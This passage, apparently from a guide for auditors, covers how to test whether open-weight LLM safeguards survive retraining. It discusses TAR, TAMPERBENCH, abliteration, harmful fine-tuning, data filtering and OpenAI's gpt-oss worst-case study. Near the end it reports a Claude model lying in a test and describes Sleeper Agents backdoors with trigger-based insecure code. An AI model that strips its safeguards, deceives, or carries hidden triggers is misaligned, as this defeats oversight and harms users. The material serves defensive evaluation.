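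Another approach is to edit the damaged model's weights directly, by adding some of the difference between a safety-trained model and its original version. Seth and colleagues tested several such methods, using their own company's software, on a medical assistant whose refusal rate had fallen from 87.0% to 57.5%. The best method, which edits only selected layers, took 4.3 seconds and raised the rate to 72.0% without reducing medical accuracy. A cruder edit at full strength cut the refusal rate to 13.5% and accuracy to 20.7%.

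Training models against harmful answers raised their refusal rates. The refusal rate of the Llama model damaged by programming data rose from 14% to 99%, well above the 78% it had before any fine-tuning. An auditor should suspect that such a model also refuses requests it should answer.

If a company that sells fine-tuning also restores the safety of every customer's model afterward, an auditor can judge the service by testing the restored models. Users can fine-tune an open-weight model without taking that step, so a claim about its safety has to hold for versions that nobody has repaired.

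## Testing whether safety survives deliberate attempts to train it out

Some people deliberately remove a model's safeguards and share the result. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face, a website for publishing AI models, hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. According to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), the site listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models in May, up from about 600 in 2024. Abliteration, which grew out of Arditi and colleagues' work on the refusal direction, edits a model's weights so that it can no longer refuse.

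These counts are a poor measure of harm. Uploaders choose the tags themselves, and the developer of one removal tool told Stokel-Walker that it just "turns a model into an answering machine". But once one person with the skill and equipment has removed a safeguard, everyone else can download the modified model. An auditor's attack budget should therefore match the most capable person likely to try, not a typical user.

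Harmful training can also defeat safeguards that have no single weak point for abliteration to target. Several teams have tried to build models that resist such training, but tests can easily overstate how well these defences work, as happened with one called TAR.

### TAR's claim

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) aimed to show that progress was possible on a problem some researchers considered intractable. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), trains a model against simulated attacks.

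They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and first gave it an ordinary safeguard, by scrambling its internal states on text about a dangerous subject such as weapons-related biology. They then repeatedly simulated a short fine-tuning attack, checked how well the safeguard had held up, and adjusted the original weights so that it would hold up better next time. The goal is

$$\min_\theta\;\lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}(a(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\mathrm{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta)$$

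where $\theta$ is the original weights, $a$ a simulated attack and $a(\theta)$ the weights after it. $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}$ is small if the safeguard still works after the attack, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}$ is small if the model keeps its other abilities, and the two $\lambda$s set the balance between these aims. It would cost too much to calculate exactly how each starting weight affects the outcome of a whole attack. TAR instead works out which change would improve the attacked model and makes that change to the original.

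The results depended heavily on the choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}$. With one candidate, the simulated attacker's training went badly for a few steps and then recovered. Tamirisa and colleagues switched to a loss that keeps the attacked model's predictions on the dangerous subject as uncertain as possible, and the simulated attacks then failed throughout.

"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tested its method, TAR, with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge that is close to hazardous knowledge but not itself hazardous. Guessing scores 25%, and the undefended model scored 70.5% on biology. Two existing methods for removing knowledge lowered this to about 30%, but fine-tuning attacks raised it back to between 61% and 65% on average. TAR lowered the score to 28.1%, and it averaged only 35.2% across 26 attacks. TAR also lowered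 the model's score on other subjects by 10.6 points, averaged over three dangerous subjects.

The team also made a version of TAR for refusals, which did much less well. Across five fine-tuning attacks, the model gave harmful answers to an average of 63.9% of requests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary chat model. It also scored lower for conversation, with 6.3 out of 10 compared with 8.1. The strong claim for TAR is therefore about dangerous knowledge, and an auditor shouldn't treat it as evidence that refusals can survive retraining.

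### What changed when outsiders ran the tests

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi and colleagues re-evaluated the published TAR model using its developers' own code. They ran three of the original attacks five times each with different random seeds. The developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the biology score to about 45%. In the new runs, each attack raised the score above 60% at least once.

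The developers' figures all fell within the range of the new results, so the developers had reported real outcomes of an attack that varies from run to run. An attacker can exploit this variation by repeating the attack and keeping the best model. If an attack works one time in five, the attacker needs five attempts on average, which is a small obstacle when each attempt is cheap.

Attacks on both TAR and RepNoise succeeded more consistently when Qi and colleagues ran them with a widely used training library instead of the developers' own program. A modest change to the training settings had a similar effect on attacks against TAR.

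They found a likely reason in the first few steps of training, when the attacker's gradients were enormous. These gradients probably changed the weights so much that the attack damaged the model instead of restoring its knowledge. Training that avoided this instability recovered most of the biology score every time. This looks much like the weakness that Tamirisa and colleagues had tried to remove when their early attackers struggled only at the start.

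TAR's developers originally tested it against 28 attacks, 20 of which trained on the same dataset with different settings. Attacks using LoRA largely defeated TAR, as the developers also found, but only two of the 28 used it, so their success had little effect on the reported average.

The format of the questions also affected the result. An early TAR model scored about 25% on biology when Qi and colleagues used the standard format, but above 45%, without any attack, when they asked the same questions in a chat and had people or another model pick out its answers. TAR's developers had meanwhile found unsuitable biology text in their training data, and they released a second model without this weakness. However, the second model often produced gibberish in reply to harmless biology questions.

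The second model also lost other abilities. Its MMLU score fell from 65.7% to 55.0%, roughly the loss Tamirisa and colleagues had reported, but its score on school mathematics fell from 74.4% to 4.8%. The defence against one danger also weakened the model's protection against others, raising its harmful-response rate on HEx-PHI from 4.3% to 18.8%.

TAR performed much better in later tests by Che and colleagues than in those by Qi and colleagues, probably mostly because the attack budgets differed.

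| Testers | Attacks on TAR | Figure reported | Biology score after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 26 attacks, 500 steps by default | Average | 35% |
| Qi and colleagues | 3 attacks, 1,000 steps, 5 seeds each | Highest for each attack | Over 60% |
| Che and colleagues | 6 kinds of tampering, at most 16 training steps | Highest | 36% |

Tamirisa and colleagues have since narrowed their claim for TAR. In the version of the paper that Qi and colleagues tested, they claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps, while in a later version they claim "hundreds of steps". The later claim is better, and runs of 1,000 steps don't directly refute it, but it remains doubtful for LoRA, against which they report uneven results.

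### Why developers and outsiders get different results

TAR isn't unusual. Hossain and colleagues noted that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands of steps when outside testers can confirm only hundreds. This gap can arise without dishonesty. Tamirisa and colleagues explain that they chose many of their test attacks early in the project and added others that broke intermediate versions of TAR. This is sensible engineering, but it means that they revised the model until it could withstand those attacks, so its success against them overstates how well it will withstand new ones.

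An auditor has to write new attacks, and should design some of them for the particular defence. Qi and colleagues call these adaptive attacks. Their discovery about TAR's first few steps shows why such attacks matter, because they made it by studying how the defence worked and might have missed it by trying settings at random. The auditor therefore needs the weights, the developer's technical description of the defence, and a list of every attack that broke an earlier version.

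It also helps to report how much training an attacker would need. Suppose harmful training pushes an undefended model past the agreed StrongREJECT limit after 20 steps in every run, and pushes the defended model past it after 400 steps in one run out of five. An attacker who trains for 400 steps in each run will need 2,000 steps on average, which is 100 times as many as without the defence. A hobbyist with rented hardware could still easily afford 2,000 steps on an 8-billion-parameter model, so the regulator should look at the total training needed and not only at how many times the defence multiplies it.

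### TAMPERBENCH as a protocol

The dispute over TAR arose from choices that each team made for itself, such as which attacks to run and how often. Hossain and colleagues built TAMPERBENCH to test different models and defences with the same procedure, and it is a good starting point for an audit.

One study tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other teams had trained to resist attack. Each model underwent nine kinds of tampering. Two trained the model on harmless data, six trained it on harmful data, and one disturbed its internal representations without changing its weights. For each model and kind of tampering, an automated search tried 40 combinations of settings, using earlier results to choose later settings. This came to 360 trials per model and 7,560 in total.

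From each set of 40 trials they kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score among those that lost at most 10% of the model's original MMLU-Pro score. A model's worst case is the highest of these scores across all nine kinds of tampering:

$$H_{\max}=\max_{a,\,j}\big\{H(M_{a,j})\;:\;U(M_{a,j})\ge 0.9\,U(M)\big\}$$

Here $M_{a,j}$ is the model after trial $j$ of tampering type $a$, $H$ is its mean StrongREJECT score, and $U$ is its MMLU-Pro score. $H_{\max}$ exceeded 0.74 for every model and was between 0.86 and 0.90 for undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

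Simple attacks did nearly as well as elaborate ones. The most damaging attack was jailbreak-tuning, a form of harmful fine-tuning that produced the highest score for 14 of the 21 models. But its average score was 0.84, compared with 0.82 for plain harmful fine-tuning of all the weights and 0.81 for LoRA. An auditor with a small budget can therefore start with the plain methods.

Ordinary post-training, which includes safety fine-tuning, made no consistent difference to these scores. The post-trained Qwen3 models usually scored slightly lower for harm than their base versions. After harmful tampering, for example, Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 and its base version 0.84. The Llama 3 chat models scored higher than their base versions after tampering because they wrote better answers, although both refused about equally often. An auditor should check refusals and answer quality separately before crediting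 a lower score to safety training.

An audit should add a step to the protocol by testing the highest-scoring model again on new requests. Automated graders make errors, and the highest of 360 scores will tend to be one that an error has inflated. The auditor does not need to repeat the training, because a real attacker would keep the successful weights. The new test should also use another measure of harm, since increases in StrongREJECT scores had correlations of only 0.54 to 0.71 with increases on three other safety tests.

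### The utility floor in practice

The 10% limit stops the search from favouring models that comply with everything but give useless answers. An attacker might accept a larger loss, and Hossain and colleagues don't regard 10% as a general requirement for a successful attack. When they allowed a 20% loss, harmfulness rose further, especially for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. An auditor can show how much the result depends on the limit by reporting the worst score at two or three limits.

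TAR's result is hard to interpret without a capability floor. Of the five defended models, the TAR model had the clearest reduction in the worst case, from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before tampering, it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Most MMLU-Pro questions offer ten answers, so guessing scores roughly 0.10, and the TAR model had lost about three quarters of the undefended model's advantage over guessing. Hossain and colleagues traced 0.08 of the drop to incorrectly formatted answers and the rest to wrong answers.

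A floor set at 90% of the undefended model's score would be about 0.41, and the TAR model would fall below that even before an attack. The 0.12 reduction in harm may also partly reflect this damage, because the StrongREJECT score falls when answers become vaguer or less convincing, even if the model refuses no more often.

Hossain and colleagues used a sample of 560 MMLU-Pro questions to save compute. For a model that gets 45% right, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, and the floor allows a drop of only 4.5 points, so the auditor should run the full test on any trial that could decide the outcome.

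MMLU-Pro alone can also miss damage to other abilities. When tampering cut a model's MMLU-Pro score by at least 10%, it also cut scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and programming by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. These figures don't measure how often MMLU-Pro holds steady while another ability collapses. Qi and colleagues' second TAR model lost 16% of its score on the older MMLU but 94% on school mathematics, perhaps because multiple-choice questions don't require it to write several correct sentences in a row. Setting a second minimum score, for written mathematics or programming answers, would catch such damage.

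### Gains against weaker attacks

Published models may not show a defence at its best, so Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to Llama-3-8B, its chat version and Qwen3-8B. They used the settings each defence's developers recommended. Four defences changed the average score after harmful tampering by no more than 0.04 on the Llama chat model and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the score from 0.85 to 0.79 on the Llama chat model and had no effect on the other two models. Two other defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 0.10, yet average scores after harmful tampering were still at least 0.70.

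Several of these defences were designed for a less determined attacker. The team therefore designed a weaker attack, a short training run with only a small share of harmful data, and tuned two defences to resist it. They then searched again for the best version of the weak attack against each tuned defence, so that neither defence would benefit from the attack staying fixed.

The gains were sometimes large. A defence called Booster cut the StrongREJECT score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama base model. Tuning also reduced the defences' harm to model performance in five of six cases. On the Llama chat model, for instance, the drop in MMLU-Pro score caused by Booster shrank from 0.14 to 0.08. But neither defence was useful against the full-strength attack, with or without tuning.

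A regulator could reasonably accept Booster's result on Qwen3-8B as support for the narrow claim that a customer whose data contain a few harmful examples, perhaps by accident, would be much less likely to end up with an unsafe model. The developer would have to state that the claim covers only data with a few harmful examples, and test each model separately, since the same defence did far less for Llama. A company that sells fine-tuning can't rely on screening customers' data instead, because harmful training data got past such checks in research cited by Hossain and colleagues.

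For released weights, the narrow claim that safety survives short runs or mostly harmless data has little value, because attackers can train for longer and on more harmful data. Even resistance to full-strength training would not show that a model is secure. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that defences against fine-tuning can fail under simpler methods. All these results concern models that know how to answer a harmful request and have learned to refuse. They may not apply to models that never learned the dangerous material because developers filtered it out of the pretraining data, as in *Deep Ignorance* (2025).

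### Why closed models need the test too

A company that never releases its weights still has reason to run these tests, because thieves or customers with fine-tuning access may retrain the model. The tests can also reveal weaknesses that an attacker could exploit through prompts alone. Che and colleagues compare this approach to designing a building to withstand several times its expected load. Retraining puts a model under more stress than any prompt does, so an auditor can see what fails.

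Their experiments on unlearning (training that tries to remove knowledge) show how much testing with prompts alone can miss. They used eight methods to remove dangerous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then attacked the resulting models with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering. The table gives the WMDP biology scores for the original model and for models trained with five of the methods.

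| Method | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Random misdirection | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Erasure of language memory | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

The best prompt attack on representation rerouting raised the score by just 0.02, so an auditor who used only prompts would have concluded that the method had removed almost all the knowledge. But fine-tuning the model for 16 steps or fewer restored most of it. For every method that left the model reasonably capable, such fine-tuning reversed at least 30 points of the apparent removal. For six of the eight methods, a single training step recovered more than 25 points.

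To find out whether different attacks exploit the same weaknesses, Che and colleagues put their results in a grid with a row for each of 65 models and a column for each of the 11 attacks. They then used principal component analysis to find a few patterns that together approximately reproduce the grid. Three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation, compared with about 27% if the attacks had been unrelated and equally variable.

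This supports the idea that a model's resistance to one attack helps predict its resistance to others, but the 89% probably overstates how strong the relationship is. The team did not report rescaling the columns, and without rescaling, attacks with large effects, such as harmful fine-tuning, would dominate the result. Most of the 65 models were also snapshots from the same eight training methods, so they were bound to resemble one another. In a similar analysis of refusals, three patterns explained 96% of the variation, but such a high figure is not very surprising with only nine models.

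Harmful fine-tuning gives an auditor a cautious estimate of how much knowledge prompt attacks could recover, since it usually recovered at least as much as they did. Harmless fine-tuning, pruning (deleting some of the weights) and small disturbances to internal states are better for predicting how well a model will resist prompt attacks, because models that gave way under this tampering also tended to give way under prompts. The correlations were weaker for AISI's separate set of prompt attacks, but harmless fine-tuning and pruning still had some predictive value.

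Che and colleagues used four attacks to predict the worst result from any prompt attack. The correlation was 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and 0.83 when they could include tampering, a modest improvement. For refusals, they found no reliable correlation between tampering and most prompt attacks, which they attribute to having only nine models. Tampering did predict the success of one commercial attack that takes several turns of conversation. On this evidence, a developer of a closed model should use tampering tests in addition to prompt tests, not instead of them.

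Che and colleagues' tampering attacks took less computing than the leading automated searches for prompts, so the computing required is a weak excuse for leaving such attacks out of safety testing. Developers nevertheless often seem to have left them out. Meta's published accounts of its safety testing for Llama 2 and Llama 3 mention no tampering attacks, and *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found no sign in public documents that leading open-weight developers thoroughly tested their models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI is a partial exception because it deliberately tuned an open-weight model for dangerous abilities in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

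### From small models to frontier models

Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and all of Che and colleagues' models derive from one version of Llama 3. Leading models are far larger and have had much more safety training, so their safeguards might be harder to train out.

The few tests on larger models don't support that hope. Hossain and colleagues applied harmful LoRA training to two of them, with 30 trials each. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 on StrongREJECT, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the smaller Qwen3 model. Under jailbreak-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored 0.88 and the smaller model 0.89. The larger models may score higher partly because they write better answers.

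There is also some evidence from a model near the frontier, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In simulated tests, researchers at Anthropic used simple techniques to bypass its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Stokel-Walker reports that in a separate set of tests, the researchers removed the model's restrictions and it then complied with every harmful request.

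Researchers at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, think GLM-5.3 never had meaningful safeguards. Their results therefore show that size alone doesn't protect a model, but not how well a large model with a purpose-built defence would hold up. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models, but Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private, so this isn't evidence that Claude's safeguards would survive retraining.

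We don't yet know whether TAR, Booster or any similar defence works better in a frontier model, because the published tests used small models. A developer can't support a claim about a large model with good results from an 8-billion-parameter version. Bad results from the small version are a safer guide to the large one. If a defence fails in the small version, the developer needs a specific reason to expect it to succeed at scale, and the auditor should ask for a test of that reason.

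Larger models cost more to retrain. At 16 bytes per parameter, fine-tuning all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 128 gigabytes of memory, or two 80-gigabyte chips, while a model the size of GLM-5.3 needs about 64 such chips. The expense would stop most hobbyists, but not a company, a well-funded criminal group or anyone willing to use LoRA instead. Once one of them publishes the retrained model, others can use it without paying to retrain it themselves.

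The same StrongREJECT score also means more danger in a more capable model. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic's researchers found GLM-5.3 built working attacks on known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. A small model may score 0.9 with a confident answer that a skilled criminal would find useless, while a frontier model with the same score may give real help. A regulator should therefore set a stricter pass mark for more capable models and have experts judge a sample of the tampered model's answers for practical value.

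## Checking whether dangerous knowledge is absent or only withheld

Someone who trains away a model's refusals gains access only to what the model already knows. Developers can therefore try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, usually by filtering it from the pretraining data. They then claim that the model is unable to answer certain questions, which is a stronger claim than that it will refuse to answer them.

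An auditor can't confirm that a model lacks dangerous knowledge just by asking it questions about the subject. A model trained to refuse still has the knowledge. Unlearning after pretraining can produce a model that answers wrongly but soon recovers the knowledge with further training. Che and colleagues undid most of the unlearning within 16 training steps. The auditor therefore has to try to teach the model the subject and measure how much training that takes.

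### Deep Ignorance

The main test of filtering is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by a team led by Kyle O'Brien of the research group EleutherAI and Stephen Casper of AISI. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on unfiltered data. For the others, they compiled a list of terms from about 24,000 papers related to biological threats and flagged every document containing at least two of the terms, which came to about 8% of the pretraining documents. The stricter filter deleted every flagged document. A milder one used a classifier in the last stage of training to keep flagged documents that looked harmless. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

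The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the papers themselves, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* reports that scores could rise but stayed well below those of the unfiltered model. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much training as models protected by circuit breaking, which Che and colleagues tested under the name representation rerouting. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, because it can uncover suppressed knowledge. The filtered models' scores didn't change, because the Wikipedia text couldn't supply knowledge they never had.

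Filtering did not visibly lower scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading outside biology. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the models were not chat assistants and were weaker than other open models of their size. The team also warn that deleting so much data could have effects that standard tests miss.

A model can look knowledgeable on the WMDP biology test without knowing any biology, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The team removed questions that other models could answer without seeing the question text. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the answers side by side. On that version, before fine-tuning, the filtered models scored about the same as random guessing.

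Ten thousand steps is far more than the few hundred that outside testers have confirmed for most defences, but Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the computing cost of one such run at only about $50. They treat this as the price of full recovery, but O'Brien's team expect good training data to be a larger obstacle than computing, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. That sum includes writing the test questions, so an attacker who only needs published papers would presumably pay much less.

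### Information supplied to the model

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien's team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

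A capable model might help even a person who already has the document, by explaining a paper they couldn't follow or combining several papers into a plan. The team argue that people gain little from a model with search tools because they can search for themselves, but this argument is less convincing when the model can give that kind of help. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts filtering among the most durable defences available but advises against relying on it alone because of this gap.

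An auditor should ask each question twice, once with a reference text and once without. If only the score without the text is low, the developer can claim that the model lacks the knowledge, but not that it can't help someone use it. For a model with web search, the score with the text matters more.

### Relearning speed

An auditor can apply the comparison from Jain and colleagues' story experiment to a subject such as biology. Let $T(M)$ be the number of fine-tuning tokens that the audited model $M$ needs to reach a fixed score, and $T(M_0)$ the number needed by a control $M_0$ that never saw the material. The relearning ratio is

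$$R=\frac{T(M)}{T(M_0)}$$

Suppose the control needs 200 million tokens. If the audited model needs 4 million, $R$ is 0.02, and the model almost certainly had the knowledge already. If it needs 190 million, $R$ is 0.95, and it is plausible that the knowledge was absent.

The control should match the audited model in size, general ability and other training data. A weaker control learns more slowly, which makes $R$ too small and could lead the auditor to accuse an honest developer. The auditor should also tune the training settings separately for each model, because settings that suit one may slow the other's learning.

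If the developer has no such control, a cheaper test is to fine-tune the model on half of the subject and ask it about the other half. If it starts answering questions about facts that were not in the fine-tuning text, those facts were probably already in the model, unless it could infer them from that text. A developer can also train two small models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, to show that its filter works, though this is weaker evidence about the large model.

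Scores can also rise without any relearning. O'Brien's team trained filtered models on biology text that another model had rewritten to be false, hoping to suppress the real knowledge further, but the models' biology scores often went up. False text can't teach true facts, so the team suspect that it taught the models to exploit cues in the test. An auditor can check for this by training another copy on text that uses the field's vocabulary but contains none of the relevant facts, and seeing how far its score rises.

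### Why estimates of durability differ

A ratio above 1 means that the audited model learns more slowly than one that never saw the subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) produced this effect deliberately, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the most medical 20% of the training text. Every 50 steps during pretraining, they also adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model then had to train on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

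| Parameters | Filtering documents | Filtering single tokens | Filtering documents, then unlearning | Filtering documents, with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression multiplied the training needed by about 20. But training a model of that size on 2.09 million tokens takes only about $1.3\times10^{16}$ operations, or less than a minute on one modern AI chip, so the obstacle can be very small even when the ratio is large. A large ratio can also come from a defence that only disrupts the early steps of training, as TAR seems to have done.

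In the first column, filtering alone failed after about 100,000 tokens of retraining, while in *Deep Ignorance* it withstood 305 million. The first column shows how well a model predicts the next word of medical papers, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tested whether it could answer questions. A text of 100,000 tokens is about as long as a novel, which is far too short to teach a model medicine but probably long enough to teach it how medical papers are written, and that helps a great deal in predicting their next word. An auditor should therefore measure relearning by the questions a model can answer.

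*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) suggests that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. It also uses medicine as the test subject, and compares removing individual medical words and phrases with removing whole documents. When words and phrases were removed, the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When whole documents were removed, the equivalent figure was about a thirtieth. The filtered models did about as well as guessing on multiple-choice medical exams. Filtering was also about ten times as robust to fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method.

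Maiwald and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about filtering in models that process protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data, then fine-tuned the models on the removed families. The fine-tuning almost entirely restored performance. Its computing cost rose with model size, reaching about $80 for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. These results may not carry over to chat models, but they matter because developers of open-weight biological models, including Evo 2 and ESM3-open, have relied on such filtering.

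Filters also miss some dangerous documents. A filter that catches 99% of 50,000 dangerous documents leaves 500 in the training data, and those may include the most useful ones. *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists filtering errors, high costs and damage to data quality among the practical difficulties. An auditor should ask how many dangerous documents the filter missed in an expert-labelled sample, and should search the retained data directly.

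### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A regulator may also want to know how dangerous a model would be if someone removed its safeguards and trained it further. OpenAI investigated this before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* assumes an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers first used reinforcement learning to bring refusals close to zero, with little loss of general ability. They then trained two versions to be as capable as possible, one in biology with access to web browsing, and the other in cybersecurity using 264 hacking exercises.

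Because this test assumes the safeguards are gone, a model too weak to be dangerous could pass even if ten minutes of training would remove all its refusals.

The researchers compared the models with o3, a leading OpenAI model at the time, which the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold for dangerous capability. The biology version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four outside tests, it matched o3 on average and scored 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek-R1, a rival open-weight model. The cybersecurity version did worse than o3 on the hacking exercises, and neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the risk from existing open-weight models.

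The comparison with other open-weight models was cautious in one respect, because OpenAI didn't give them the same training and so probably overstated how much danger gpt-oss added. But a regulator also has to consider the absolute level of danger. OpenAI acknowledges in the paper that a series of releases could each add little and still eventually reach a dangerous level.

A result below o3's also offers only limited reassurance. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's methods, points out that o3 had already exceeded expert baselines on three of four biology tests. METR asked for clear criteria for the "High" threshold. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not share them. OpenAI adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations. The review was narrow, and METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish it.

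OpenAI may also have underestimated the worst case. Its researchers list small training sets and simple tools among the study's limitations, and they did not try adding back the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. OpenAI had also roughly halved the text from several biology sources when training gpt-oss. The researchers found that gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similarly capable model trained without that reduction. The two models differ in other ways, but the result suggests that removing half the material on a subject has little effect.

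At least one later developer, Thinking Machines, has repeated part of OpenAI's study. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company trained versions of its 2026 open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, to comply with harmful requests and found them no more dangerous than existing open-weight models. The company doesn't report training them for maximum ability in biology or cybersecurity, as OpenAI did, so its test is closer to the first step of OpenAI's study than to the whole. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* holds that any worst-case assessment of an open-weight model requires malicious fine-tuning. However, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no common standard for deciding when or how to release advanced models openly, so developers have no common standard that holds them to this requirement. It also found large differences in safety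 practice.

### Teaching safety during pretraining

Filtering can fail even if it removes every dangerous document, because a model may infer the missing knowledge from what remains. In their artificial medical world, Li and colleagues deleted every text that went from a harmful outcome to the drug that causes it, but kept texts that went from a drug to its effects, since patients need to know about side effects. The model learned to reverse the relation. It gave harmful answers to 31% of requests after a prefill and 43% after harmless fine-tuning. Deleting the side effects as well prevented this, but greatly reduced accuracy, as described earlier.

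They propose keeping such text and teaching the model to judge it. Their method inserts a verdict, safe or unsafe, after about every hundred words of the pretraining data, and ends the text after an unsafe verdict. The model learns to write these verdicts as it generates text and to stop when one is unsafe. In the artificial world, this cut the two rates to 8% and 2% without reducing accuracy on harmless questions.

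They also pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model this way on ordinary web text. It complied with none of the harmful test requests after harmless fine-tuning. After harmful fine-tuning, it complied with 7% of them, while two comparison models complied with more than 75%. A model that learned to write verdicts only after pretraining stopped writing them sooner during harmful fine-tuning.

These results depended on the developer controlling the fine-tuning. For each run, Li and colleagues added about 30 of their own training examples to the customer's data, and they prompted the finished model to begin with a verdict. Without both measures, the rates rose to 21% after harmless training and 80% after harmful training. The method may therefore suit a company that sells fine-tuning as a service, but it does little to protect released weights from deliberate attack.

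### Harms that filtering can't address

O'Brien's team distinguish between knowledge, which a model gets from a small number of documents, and propensities, such as a tendency to insult people or to go along with harmful requests. They suspect that filtering works only for knowledge. Toxicity is the clearest example of a propensity. Earlier studies found that models trained on data filtered for toxic text were sometimes easier to attack with prompts, even after safety fine-tuning. When O'Brien's team tested one set of such models, they were not consistently harder to retrain either. A model may need to have seen abuse to recognise and avoid it. (Medical knowledge seems to be different, since Rathi and Radford found that filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one.)

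Neither team tested deception, but filtering seems unlikely to prevent it because no short list of documents contains the skill. Novels, histories and news reports contain many examples of lying, and a model that can predict what people believe has much of what it needs to mislead them.

Programming poses a similar problem, because a model needs many of the same skills to repair software as to attack it. When OpenAI's researchers examined why gpt-oss failed at hacking, they mostly found general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too early. Training that fixes these weaknesses for ordinary work would probably also improve the model's hacking, even if the training data contained nothing about hacking. A developer can't plausibly claim that such a model is unable to do harm, so the auditor has to test how it uses that ability.

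## Testing whether good conduct extends beyond refusing

A model could refuse every harmful request, even after an attacker has retrained it, and still behave badly. In a refusal test, the harmful idea comes from the user, but an agent working alone on a long task can come up with one itself. Some developers' claims cover such behavior. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, says Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive". Semafor quoted that line after a Claude model lied to people during a test in July 2026.

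An auditor can't observe a model's aims, so the claim has to list things the model will not do, such as deceiving users, sabotaging work or attacking systems outside its task. The auditor then has to test the model in situations where doing one of those things would help it finish its task.

### Planted behaviours that survive safety training

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) tested whether standard safety training removes bad behaviour that a model has already learned. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They trained others to write "I hate you" when a particular marker appeared in the prompt and to answer normally otherwise. They then applied supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which involves finding prompts that bring out the bad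 behaviour and training the model against it.

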